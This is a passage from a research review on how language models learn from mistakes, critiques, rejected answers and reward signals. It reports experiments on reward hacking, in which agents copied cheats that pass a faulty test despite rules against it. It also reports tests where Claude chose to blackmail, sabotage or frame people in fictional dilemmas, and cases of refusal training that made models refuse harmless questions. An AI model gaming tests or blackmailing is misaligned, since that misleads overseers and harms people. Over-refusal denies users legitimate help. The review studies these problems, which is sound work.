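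Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, measured how much comes back and proposed a remedy. They built six training sets in which 95% of the answers showed both a wanted and an unwanted trait, and the other 5% showed only the wanted one. Their remedy, stratified inoculation prompting, labels only the examples that show both traits. The examples that show only the wanted trait are repeated to fill a quarter of the training run, and they get a variety of other prompts. Some of these prompts are ordinary, some are instructions to do the opposite of the bad behaviour, and some are irrelevant facts, such as that honey keeps for a very long time.

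The table shows how strongly each unwanted trait appeared under an ordinary prompt, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Unwanted trait | Before training | No label | Label on every example | Label on mixed examples only, clean ones repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering agreement | 27.8 | 69.2 | 47.1 | 22.9 |
| Capital letters | 4.9 | 83.0 | 11.5 | 4.7 |
| Poetic style | 7.1 | 67.4 | 16.4 | 11.4 |
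| Dangerous sports advice | 16.1 | 81.8 | 58.3 | 22.5 |
| Harmful financial advice | 8.0 | 89.9 | 76.7 | 17.4 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 22.9 | 94.7 | 73.3 | 22.9 |

Labelling every example prevented 85% to 92% of the increase in capital letters and poetic style, but only 16% to 36% of the increase in harmful advice. One possible reason is that safety training makes models less likely to follow an instruction such as "You give dangerous medical advice". The instruction would then produce little of the behaviour before fine-tuning and, by the formula above, give little protection.

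The label did more to stop harmful advice from spreading to other subjects. After training on harmful financial advice without a label, 76.0% of the model's coherent answers to unrelated questions were harmful. Labelling every example reduced this to 28.5%, and the remedy reduced it to 12.6%. For medical advice, the figures were 59.9%, 29.3% and 10.6%. The financial figures are less reliable because they exclude the models' many incoherent answers. With the remedy, fewer than 40% of the answers were coherent.

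Prompts could bring out the unwanted trait even when they contained no request for it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried six kinds of these prompts, including negations such as "You do not give reckless financial advice" and prompts that only shared a word with the label. When every example was labelled, the average score for capital letters was 31.1 across these prompts, compared with 11.5 under the ordinary prompt. With the remedy, the average across these prompts was 5.2.

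Labelling every example sometimes weakened the wanted trait as well. One training set taught models to state how confident they were, but also to write in a poetic style. The score for stating confidence was 83.4 without a label, 67.9 with the label on every example and 81.0 with the remedy. Financial advice was an exception, as the wanted trait, technical vocabulary, scored 87.9 with the label on every example and 80.1 with the remedy.

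Repeating the clean examples explains only part of the improvement. When the researchers repeated them just as often but kept the label on every example, the models did better than with plain inoculation prompting and worse than with the remedy. Bad examples mistakenly sorted as clean made the unwanted trait leak much more, while labelling clean examples by mistake did little harm. It is therefore safer to label an example when a developer is unsure whether it is clean.

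The remedy does not remove what the model has learned. When the researchers used the original training instruction again, the model trained on capital letters scored 90.6. Replacing some of the labelled bad answers with clean ones weakened this response but did not eliminate it.

### Does a model refuse better if it knows the answer?

Labels can also help a model decide what to refuse. Some knowledge has legitimate uses but could also help people cause harm. A model that learns to refuse hazardous questions may start refusing harmless ones on related subjects. Lee and colleagues try to avoid this by teaching the model the hazardous answers and the refusals together.

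In their method, Token Inoculation, the researchers first continue the model's general training on text with a special token before each hazardous sentence. They then fine-tune the model to answer hazardous questions when the token is present and refuse when it is absent. The company that runs the model never supplies the token in normal use, so the model should refuse. Users gain nothing by typing the token themselves, which slightly raised the refusal rate in a test, from 86.3% to 88.8%.

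The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B on multiple-choice questions. The ordinary refusal training used the same refusals and harmless examples, but not the hazardous answers.

| Version of the model | Accuracy on hazardous questions | Accuracy on general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 1.9% | 47.9% |

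Ordinary refusal training blocked more of the hazardous answers than Token Inoculation but made the model much less useful. Of 166 questions from a harmless neighbouring subject, the model refused 97 after refusal training and 33 after Token Inoculation. The size of Token Inoculation's advantage is uncertain, because the results of refusal training varied widely between runs. On another model, Phi-4, the two methods scored similarly on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, with 0.79 for Token Inoculation and 0.76 for refusal training.

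Lee and colleagues think that a model refuses more precisely when it can represent the answer it has to withhold. To test this, they varied the share of correct answers in the hazardous training data from 30% to 100% over 24 runs. Models that showed more hazardous knowledge with the token present tended to be better at refusing hazardous questions without refusing harmless ones (correlation of 0.54).

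The result supports the researchers' idea but does not prove it. They assigned the share of correct answers at random, but the correlation is with the knowledge each model kept, which also varied for other reasons. A training run that went well overall could have produced both more knowledge and better refusals. The method also assumes that users cannot obtain the model itself, since anyone who did would have access to the hazardous knowledge.

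### Do models copy a cheat that they know someone rejected?

A "rejected" label is closer to the cross on a pupil's paper. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested such labels on AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools. The agents saw the labelled examples while they worked, without any fine-tuning, so the experiments show how models use a label they can see, not what they would learn from it in training.

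Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and required agents to report a task they could not complete. Before submitting, agents could open a record of their teammates' code. This record contained a cheat, and Vaid changed only its label.

Nearly every agent copied a cheat that the record listed as accepted. In one experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw these cheats still cheated.

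Some of those 59 might have cheated anyway. In a separate experiment with no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 agents (44%) cheated when told that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, and 4 of 68 (6%) cheated when the instructions did not mention acceptance. The 34% falls between these rates, so it does not show how much harm the rejected example did. The 68% after the audit is stronger evidence that models copy examples labelled as rejected.

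One explanation Vaid considers is that the record gives agents a method for passing the faulty test. No honest program can pass it, but a rejected cheat still shows an agent how to, and labelling the cheat as rejected doesn't remove that information.

More detailed warnings worked better. When an honest agent posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, the number of agents that copied an unlabelled cheat fell from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. But once the record listed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after reading the warning.

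The experiments with rejected cheats used only GPT-5.6 Luna, and other models may respond differently. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when shown an accepted cheat.

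## Do language models need errors to be explained or corrected?

Language models do not always need an explanation of an error, but training on explanations usually helps. When researchers put wrong answers beside right ones in a prompt, models did slightly better on average when the errors were not explained. In fine-tuning, models gained more from explanations than from corrections alone. But those explanations mostly came from a stronger model or from one that had seen the correct answers, and much of the gain depends on that extra knowledge.

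### Wrong and right answers in a prompt

*LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context* (Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models on four sets of mathematics problems. It did not change the models' parameters, so they kept nothing from the examples once the examples were removed from the prompt.

Each prompt began with eight example problems. In one version, each example had only a correct solution. In another, a wrong solution labelled "Incorrect" came before the correct one. The third version added GPT-4's explanation of what was wrong and how to fix it. The table shows how many new problems the seven models then solved on average.

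| Problems | Correct solutions only | Wrong and correct | Wrong and correct, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 71.4% | 75.1% | 72.6% |
| ASDiv (more varied school problems) | 82.3% | 82.2% | 81.2% |
| AQuA (algebra from admissions tests) | 36.6% | 39.0% | 36.2% |
| PRM800K (competition problems) | 29.9% | 30.4% | 29.3% |

Adding explanations lowered the average score on every problem set. Besides solving new problems, the models had to judge whether solutions were right and repair wrong ones. Across all combinations of model, problem set and task, models given wrong and correct solutions without explanations did better than models also given explanations in 88% of cases, and better than models given only correct solutions in 85%. The gain over correct solutions alone was larger for repairing solutions (4.4 percentage points) than for solving new problems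 (1.6).

Some models did worse when given examples of errors. Command R solved 63.1% of the GSM8K problems when given only correct solutions, 60.5% when also given wrong ones, and 56.7% when explanations were added. On ASDiv, adding wrong solutions lowered its score from 77.6% to 70.1%.

Wrong solutions also make a prompt longer, so Alazraki and colleagues tried 14 correct examples instead of eight. The eight pairs of wrong and correct solutions still did better in over 80% of cases. But when models solved new problems, the extra correct examples often removed much of the pairs' advantage. Command R+ solved 69.7% of the GSM8K problems with eight correct examples, 77.2% with 14, and 79.9% with the eight pairs. Command R, its later version and WizardLM all solved more of these problems with 14 correct examples than with the pairs.

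Perhaps explanations did not help because the models could already work them out. Human raters used a scale from 0 to 2 to score 300 explanations that the models wrote while judging GSM8K solutions. The average was 0.68 after prompts with only correct solutions, 0.98 after prompts with wrong and correct ones, and 1.01 after prompts that included explanations. A child who believes that longer decimals are larger may be unable to work out why that is wrong, which could be why people learn more from errors that come with an explanation.

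A later method chooses the errors to suit the question. In *The Value of Being Wrong* (2026), a model that answers questions about images makes a first guess, and the system adds past mistakes of the same kind to the prompt. The method relies on the finding that the model repeats the same confusions, such as mistaking one category for another. It also leaves the parameters unchanged.

### Training on corrections

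In *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner*, an early project on fine-tuning with corrected errors, An, Ma and colleagues (2023) collected wrong solutions from several models. They asked GPT-4 to identify the first wrong step in each, explain the mistake and finish the problem correctly, and they kept only corrections that reached the right final answer. During training, the prompt contained the wrong solution, and only the correction counted toward the loss.

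Adding these corrections to ordinary solved examples raised the GSM8K scores of five LLaMA models by 1.5 to 2.9 points. But the models trained with corrections also had more data, about 45,000 examples compared with 32,000. When both training sets had 45,000 examples, every model except the smallest, LLaMA-2-7B, still did better with corrections.

An and colleagues also compared training with and without corrections on two models, using the same number of training tokens. LLaMA-2-70B scored 83.5% with corrections and 82.1% without, a difference of about 18 problems out of 1,319. The smaller LLaMA-2-13B scored 65.7% with corrections and 64.2% without. For every model, the researchers reported the best of 20 versions saved during training, which makes differences this small less reliable.

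In the comparison with 45,000 examples, both groups of models got nearly the same help from GPT-4. The models without corrections still trained on GPT-4's corrected solutions as ordinary examples, and lacked only the wrong solutions and the comments on them. LLaMA-2-70B scored noticeably lower when the corrections left out either the explanation or the corrected solution. Leaving out the location of the wrong step mattered less, presumably because the explanation makes it clear. Manson and Ayres similarly found no benefit from red crosses when pupils had a full solution to compare with their own.

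The method needed a strong model to write the corrections. When the researchers used GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4, nearly half of the 20 corrections they checked were poor. GPT-4 corrected 37.5% of LLaMA-2-70B's wrong solutions to competition problems but only 8% of its own, partly because the problems it got wrong were harder.

### Training on criticism

Critique fine-tuning goes further by removing solutions from the training target. The prompt contains a question and an answer, and the model learns to write a critique of that answer. After training, the model answers questions directly, without writing a critique.

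Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, had GPT-4o criticise answers, which were often wrong, to 50,000 questions from educational websites. They compared fine-tuning on these critiques with three kinds of ordinary fine-tuning, each on 50,000 examples. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Training target | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
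| No fine-tuning | 20.3% | 37.4% | 37.8% |
| The original answers | 16.1% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| Original answers that GPT-4o judged correct | 21.8% | 38.2% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o's own answers | 24.0% | 36.8% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4o's critiques of the original answers | 27.5% | 48.6% | 57.1% |

Training on the original answers lowered all three models' scores, and Qwen2.5-7B lost 17 points. It gained 11 points when it was given the same answers in the prompt and trained to write critiques of them. Faulty answers can evidently harm or help a model, depending on whether it learns to imitate or critique them.

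The last two rows give the fairest comparison, because they use the same questions, number of examples and teacher. Models trained on critiques score 3.5 to 11.8 points higher than those trained on answers. Critiques are usually longer than answers, but length explains only part of the difference. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 55.2% when trained only on critiques about as long as ordinary answers, still 4.8 points higher than when trained on GPT-4o's answers.

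The quality of the teacher mattered too. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 52.0% when trained on critiques by the weaker GPT-4o-mini, five points less than with GPT-4o's critiques and only 1.6 points more than with GPT-4o's own answers. Even GPT-4o made mistakes, with inaccuracies in about a fifth of the 50 critiques that the researchers checked by hand.

These results don't show that the errors were responsible. GPT-4o judged about 56% of the criticised answers to be correct, so many of the critiques explained why an answer was right. To isolate the effect of the errors, researchers would have to train one model on critiques of wrong answers and another on critiques of right ones.

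A model can also write the critiques itself. According to *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026), self-critique fine-tuning trains a model on its own successful revisions. This removes the outside critic but still requires a way to check which revisions succeeded. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) compared training a model on its own critiques with training it on critiques by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. On a 2024 mathematics contest, both versions solved 23.3% of the problems at the first attempt. After one round of correcting its own work, the version trained on its own critiques reached 33.3% and the version trained on DeepSeek-R1's critiques reached 40.0%, a difference of two problems out of 30.

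### Errors followed at once by corrections

A model might benefit from corrections without an explanation or a teacher. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this with word problems that a program wrote and solved. Each solution calculates one quantity after another. The researchers inserted errors that named a quantity that could not be calculated yet, and followed each error with a marker meaning "go back" and then a correct step.

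One experiment compared models trained from scratch on error-free solutions with models trained from scratch on solutions containing corrected errors. Both groups trained on the same number of tokens, so the models given errors saw fewer problems. They still did better, especially on problems longer than any in training. On the hardest problems in one set, accuracy rose from 78% to 94% when a program had inserted errors into the training solutions at a rate of 50%.

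The models rarely copied the errors. When the error rate was 20%, they went back to correct a step fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, even on long problems. At each point in the training data, a correct step was more likely than an error, and the errors were spread over many wrong steps. Excluding the errors from the loss was unnecessary because it made little difference.

Imitation errors also improved accuracy. In this simpler version, the program inserted a step from later in the solution, which might already have been possible to calculate, and then returned to the original step. Average accuracy across all the tests was 91.8% with error-free training, as high as 95.5% with imitation errors, and as high as 97.7% with real ones. This suggests that much of the benefit came from practice in recovering from a premature step.

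Fine-tuning was less successful. Ye and colleagues took models trained on error-free solutions and fine-tuned them with LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the original parameters and training a small number of added ones. Average accuracy often fell and never rose much. With an error rate of 20%, it ranged from 85.2% to 92.9% depending on the settings. Fine-tuning all the parameters raised it to 96.9%, but took as many tokens as the original training. An and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem. As they added more corrections, full fine-tuning kept improving their models, while a method similar to LoRA brought only slight gains.

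The models did register their errors, since Ye and colleagues could tell from a model's internal activity, with 99% accuracy, whether a step was possible. But when they used this signal to make the model try again after a bad step, accuracy on one set of hard problems rose only from 78% to 80%. Detecting a wrong step does not provide a better one, just as a cross beside an answer does not show a pupil how to correct it.

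### The error, the explanation or the teacher?

*Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) came closest to separating the three. Four models, acting as agents, attempted customer service tasks for an airline and a shop, and shopping tasks in a simulated online store. An expert model then reviewed every action and, for each wrong one, wrote a critique and a corrected action. The expert could see information the agents never had, such as the correct actions and the criteria for success.

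The researchers then fine-tuned each model in four ways, using the same attempts and the same expert comments. The table shows the average success rate of the four models.

| Training on the wrong actions | Customer service | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 45.0% | 40.7% |
| Corrected action, with the error removed from the prompt | 51.1% | 51.3% |
| Corrected action, with the error in the prompt | 52.7% | 52.2% |
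| Critique only, with the error in the prompt | 56.1% | 58.8% |
| Critique and corrected action, with the error in the prompt | 57.1% | 62.0% |

Showing models the error before its correction produced only a small average gain, which came entirely from one model, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B. For the three Gemma models, the difference was about zero. Explanations helped more. Models trained to write only the critique did better than models trained to write only the correction in all eight combinations of model and setting, by an average of 5.0 points. Much of this average came from Nemotron's gain of nearly 18 points in online shopping. The other seven combinations averaged a gain of 3.1 points.

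These comparisons used the same number of examples, but critiques are probably longer than corrected actions, so the amount of text may have differed. Critiques also convey more of what the expert knows. For instance, a corrected action might cancel an order, while a critique can include the company rule that requires the cancellation.

When the expert no longer had the correct actions and criteria, the three smaller models' success rate in customer service fell by an average of 7.5 points. Two of the three then did worse than models trained only on corrected actions from an expert that had this information.

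A stronger teacher was less important. The largest model, Gemma 4 31B, also served as the expert, so it trained on critiques of its own work. Its success rate rose by 4.3 points in customer service and 7.9 in shopping, though it had access to the correct actions when it wrote the critiques. Copying the expert's successful behaviour did not always help the smaller models. In shopping, it reduced their success rates to between 15% and 19%, well below where they started, because they kept searching until they ran out of turns. But in customer service, two of the three did better by copying the expert than by training on its critiques.

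Other recent methods try to do without a strong teacher. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) proposes having a weaker model comment on a stronger model's answers. The stronger model then learns to answer without the comments as it would have answered with them. In *Semantic Soft Bootstrapping* (2025), a model is given one of its correct answers and an example of its most common wrong answer, and writes a better solution that warns of likely mistakes. The prompt is of the kind that Alazraki and colleagues studied, but here the resulting solution is used as fine-tuning data. The method still requires knowing which answer is correct.

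### Do reasons matter when training good behaviour?

Explanations can also help when the training data contains no errors. In the Anthropic report *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then fine-tuned it on examples of good behaviour.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
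|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advising users on their own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the second and third rows, the assistant behaves well in every example. To get more reasoning, the researchers gave the model an extra instruction while it wrote the examples, such as a description of an assistant that is open about its uncertainty and opposed to deception, then removed the instruction before training. The results were similar when every set had 8,000 examples, so the amount of data does not explain the difference. The instruction may have changed more than the reasoning, but the result shows that copying the right action was not enough.

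In the advice data, a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. This data looked much less like the test than the largest set did, but it worked as well with less than a twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on it also did best on a broader audit of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling the test. That model almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differed in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

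Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice examples it was trained on, so a stronger teacher cannot explain the gain from them. However, when it rewrote each answer in the last step, its prompt included the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. The constitution seems to have helped in much the same way as the correct actions that Zeng and colleagues showed their expert, by giving the model information that it could use when writing the training data but would not have in its prompt later.

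Developers can also train on such information more directly. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories described difficult but ordinary conversations, and none targeted blackmail. The researchers do not know which features of the stories were necessary, but suggest that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

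## What happens when training pushes a model away from wrong answers?

When training makes a wrong answer less likely, other answers become more likely, and those that were already likely usually gain the most. The model improves if the correct answer is among those. Otherwise it may replace one wrong answer with another. Penalising wrong answers therefore tends to help models that already get many answers right. Preference training pairs each rejected answer with a better one, but it can make the better answer less likely too.

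### How preference training uses a rejected answer

Training on human preferences used to take two stages. Developers trained a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then used reinforcement learning to make the language model write answers with high predicted rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, replaced both stages with a single loss. For a question with a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

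$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

π is the probability the model gives an answer, and π_ref is the probability from the reference model, a frozen copy made before this training. Each fraction shows how much training has changed an answer's probability. The function σ again gives a number between 0 and 1. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model.

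The loss assumes that people's choice between two answers depends only on the difference in reward. Rafailov and colleagues showed that in the best model for a given reward, the logarithm of each fraction equals the answer's reward divided by β, minus a term that is the same for every answer to the question. Subtracting one logarithm from the other removes this term, so developers don't need a separate reward model.

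Suppose the chosen answer is "0.7" and the rejected one is "0.25", and the model initially gives them probabilities of 75% and 20%. The table shows the loss, with β = 1, before training and for two possible outcomes of training.

| | "0.7" (chosen) | "0.25" (rejected) | Any other answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75% | 20% | 5% | 0.69 |
| The chosen answer gains | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.38 |
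| Both answers lose | 60% | 5% | 35% | 0.27 |

The last outcome has the lowest loss, although the model gives the correct answer less often than it did before training. The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers change relative to each other, and has no term for the 35% of probability that went to other answers.

The push also varies from pair to pair. It is strongest when training has so far favoured the rejected answer over the chosen one, and it weakens as training comes to favour the chosen answer. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

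In preference training, the rejected answers may matter most on unfamiliar questions. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025), the chosen answers had the most influence on the model early in training. Later, the rejected answers had more influence on questions unlike those in the training data, but there was no clear shift of this kind on familiar questions. This might help explain why preference training often generalises better than supervised fine-tuning.

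### Where does the lost probability go?

A model gives every possible answer a raw score, called a logit. It turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing each result by their sum. For example, if a question has only three possible answers, the model might give the correct answer a probability of 0.2, wrong answer A 0.5 and wrong answer B 0.3. It answers A, and training penalises A with one step that lowers log π(A), where π(A) is the probability of A.

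Raising A's own logit slightly would increase log π(A) at a rate of 1 − π(A). Raising another answer's logit would decrease log π(A) at a rate equal to that answer's probability. A step of size 1 in the direction that lowers log π(A) therefore changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_A = -(1-\pi_A), \qquad \Delta z_v = \pi_v \text{ for every other answer } v$$

To get the new probabilities, we multiply each old one by *e* to the power of the change in its logit, then divide each result by their sum. The table shows the new probabilities for the model above and for one that initially favours the correct answer.

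| | Correct answer | Wrong answer A | Wrong answer B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model that favours A** | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Change in logit | +0.20 | −0.50 | +0.30 | |
| Probability before dividing | 0.244 | 0.303 | 0.405 | 0.953 |
| New probability | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 1 |
| **Model that favours the correct answer** | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Change in logit | +0.50 | −0.70 | +0.20 | |
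| Probability before dividing | 0.824 | 0.149 | 0.244 | 1.218 |
| New probability | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1 |

In the model that favoured A, wrong answer B gains about twice as much probability as the correct answer and becomes the most likely answer. In the other model, nearly all the probability that A loses goes to the correct answer. The same penalty lowers A's probability in both models, but which answer replaces A depends on what each model already favours.

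Further penalties can still lead to the right answer. If the model that favoured A now answers B and training penalises B in the same way, the probabilities become 0.33 for the correct answer, 0.43 for A and 0.24 for B. As this repeats, the most likely answer alternates between A and B, and the probability of the correct answer slowly catches up. However, this example has only two wrong answers, and a real question has a vast number.

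A reward works faster because it also specifies which answer should replace the wrong one. If training had instead rewarded the correct answer with one step of the same size, the model that favoured A would have moved to 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23. Both wrong answers become less likely without anyone identifying them. *Improving Reasoning Ability via Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation under Positive Rollouts* (2026) proves more generally that training on correct answers alone lowers the logit of every incorrect one. However, training can reward a correct answer only after someone supplies it or the model produces it.

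### Why the chosen answer can become less likely

By 2024, several teams had noticed that preference training often made both answers in a pair less likely. Some blamed limited model capacity or the complexity of the training data. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found the same problem in a far simpler setting. They trained each model on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, using single-token answers. The table shows some of the results, averaged over ten prompts.

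| Model | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Chosen answer's probability, before and at its lowest | Answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 99%, then 3% | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 98%, then 39% | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 85%, then 1% | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 65%, then 44% | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

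A shift from "Yes" to "yes" is harmless, but training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make it start answering "Yes". Razin and colleagues explain this by how a model represents tokens. Each token has a list of numbers that partly encodes its meaning, and the update favours tokens whose numbers resemble the difference between those of the chosen and rejected answers. Because "No" and "Never" have similar meanings, subtracting one list from the other removes much of what makes "No" a negative answer. The resulting numbers can resemble those of an unrelated or opposite word.

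The same thing happened with full-length answers. Razin and colleagues had two models write pairs of answers to unsafe requests and trained each model to prefer refusals. Both models were already fairly cautious, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The models were trained only to refuse, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the drop.

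The researchers then scored how similarly the model represented the two answers in each pair. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term for the chosen answer also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less. This term directly trains the model to keep the chosen answer probable, which the preference loss does not do.

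Another cause is pushing down an answer the model would hardly ever give. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. The formula from the worked example reproduces it. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.20, wrong answer A has 0.01 and wrong answer B has 0.79. One step against A lowers the correct answer to 0.12 and raises B to 0.88. The step raised B's logit so much that B gained far more probability than A had to lose, and the rest came from the correct answer.

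Later methods limit this push. *RIFT* (2026) penalises tokens the model wrongly favours much more heavily than those that are already unlikely. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) also softens the pressure on the rejected answer. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, traces the squeezing to rejected answers that are too easy to tell from the chosen ones. It concludes that the problem is the unregulated push against these answers, not preference training itself.

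### Can a model learn from penalties alone?

Reinforcement learning usually combines rewards with penalties. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, the model attempts each question several times, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Attempts that score above the average become more likely and those below it less likely.

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempt 7,500 mathematics problems eight times each. One version of the model learned only from its correct attempts and another only from its wrong ones. The researchers then gave each version 256 attempts at every test problem. The table shows how often a single attempt succeeded and how many problems each version solved at least once.

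| Training | MATH, one attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, one attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Rewards only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Penalties only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, with rewards at a tenth of their strength | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

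The model trained only on penalties gained 12.5 points on MATH, although training never reinforced a correct answer. It could also still solve the full range of problems it had solved before, while the model trained only on rewards could no longer solve some of them. The differences on AIME are less certain because the competition has only 30 problems, so scores of 53.3% and 46.7% are two problems apart.

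Rewards narrow the range of solutions a model produces because they favour the correct ones it happens to find. *F-GRPO* (2026) shows mathematically that a correct solution the model did not try can lose probability as a result, whereas penalising a wrong attempt shifts probability to every other answer, including the untried correct one.

A penalty on a failed attempt applies to all of its tokens, including those in valid steps. The harm is limited because if the model gives a token a probability of 99%, an update against it lowers its logit by only 0.01. Ordinary grammar and routine calculations therefore change little, while choices the model is less sure of change more. Zhu and colleagues also point out that penalties stop once the model no longer makes the mistake.

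Zhu and colleagues' results with Qwen3-4B suggest that the model already had the skill before training. In its thinking mode, the model solves 94.5% of the MATH problems at the first attempt. With that mode switched off for both training and testing, penalties alone brought it to 94.0%, while rewards alone did not improve it.

Penalties alone eventually stop working, though. Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline noticeably after hundreds of training steps, and they tested mostly Qwen models. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models:

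- Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved with penalties alone or rewards alone, but less than with both.
- A model already fine-tuned on reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 got worse with either alone and improved steadily only with both.
- Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress with penalties alone and eventually wrote garbled text.

We would expect this garbled text if penalties keep taking probability from likely tokens without specifying a replacement, because some of that probability ends up on tokens that make no sense. But with rewards alone, Qwen3-8B-Base learned for a time to guess answers without working them out. Tang and colleagues varied the balance on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and got the best results on new problems when rewards had half the weight of penalties. Zhu and colleagues also did best with weak rewards. A small reward may be enough to direct the probability that penalties remove toward correct answers.

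### When wrong answers earn the reward

One reason to be careful with all results on Qwen2.5-Math is that its score can rise even when it is rewarded for wrong answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) asked the model each training question 64 times, kept the questions on which its most common answer was wrong, and rewarded it for giving that wrong answer. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose by 24.1 points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4.

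Wrong and random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, and made some of them worse. Shao and colleagues favour the explanation that training brought out a habit the Qwen model already had. Before training, 65% of its solutions contained Python code, although it could not run it. The model was right in 60.9% of the solutions with code and 28.0% of those without. Training with most of the rewards quickly raised the share with code to about 90%.

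A simpler intervention supports this. Making the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without training. The same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. But code cannot be the whole explanation, because rewarding wrong answers still improved performance on MATH-500 when the researchers rewarded only those without Python.

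Shao and colleagues also suggest that many of the rewarded wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the solutions contained mostly good reasoning. In this respect, they resemble the failed solutions that models benefited from imitating.

The gains also may not reflect better mathematics. On AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the models' original training, the weak and wrong rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that such training activates memorised answers. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that training should at least beat better prompting, which requires no training. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues themselves warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect real improvements in ability.

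Zhu and colleagues got their main results with this model. Their penalties may therefore have helped partly by bringing out a habit such as writing code. That would fit their view that penalties refine existing knowledge, and would explain why Tang and colleagues could not get the same benefit from other models.

### How good must the model be already?

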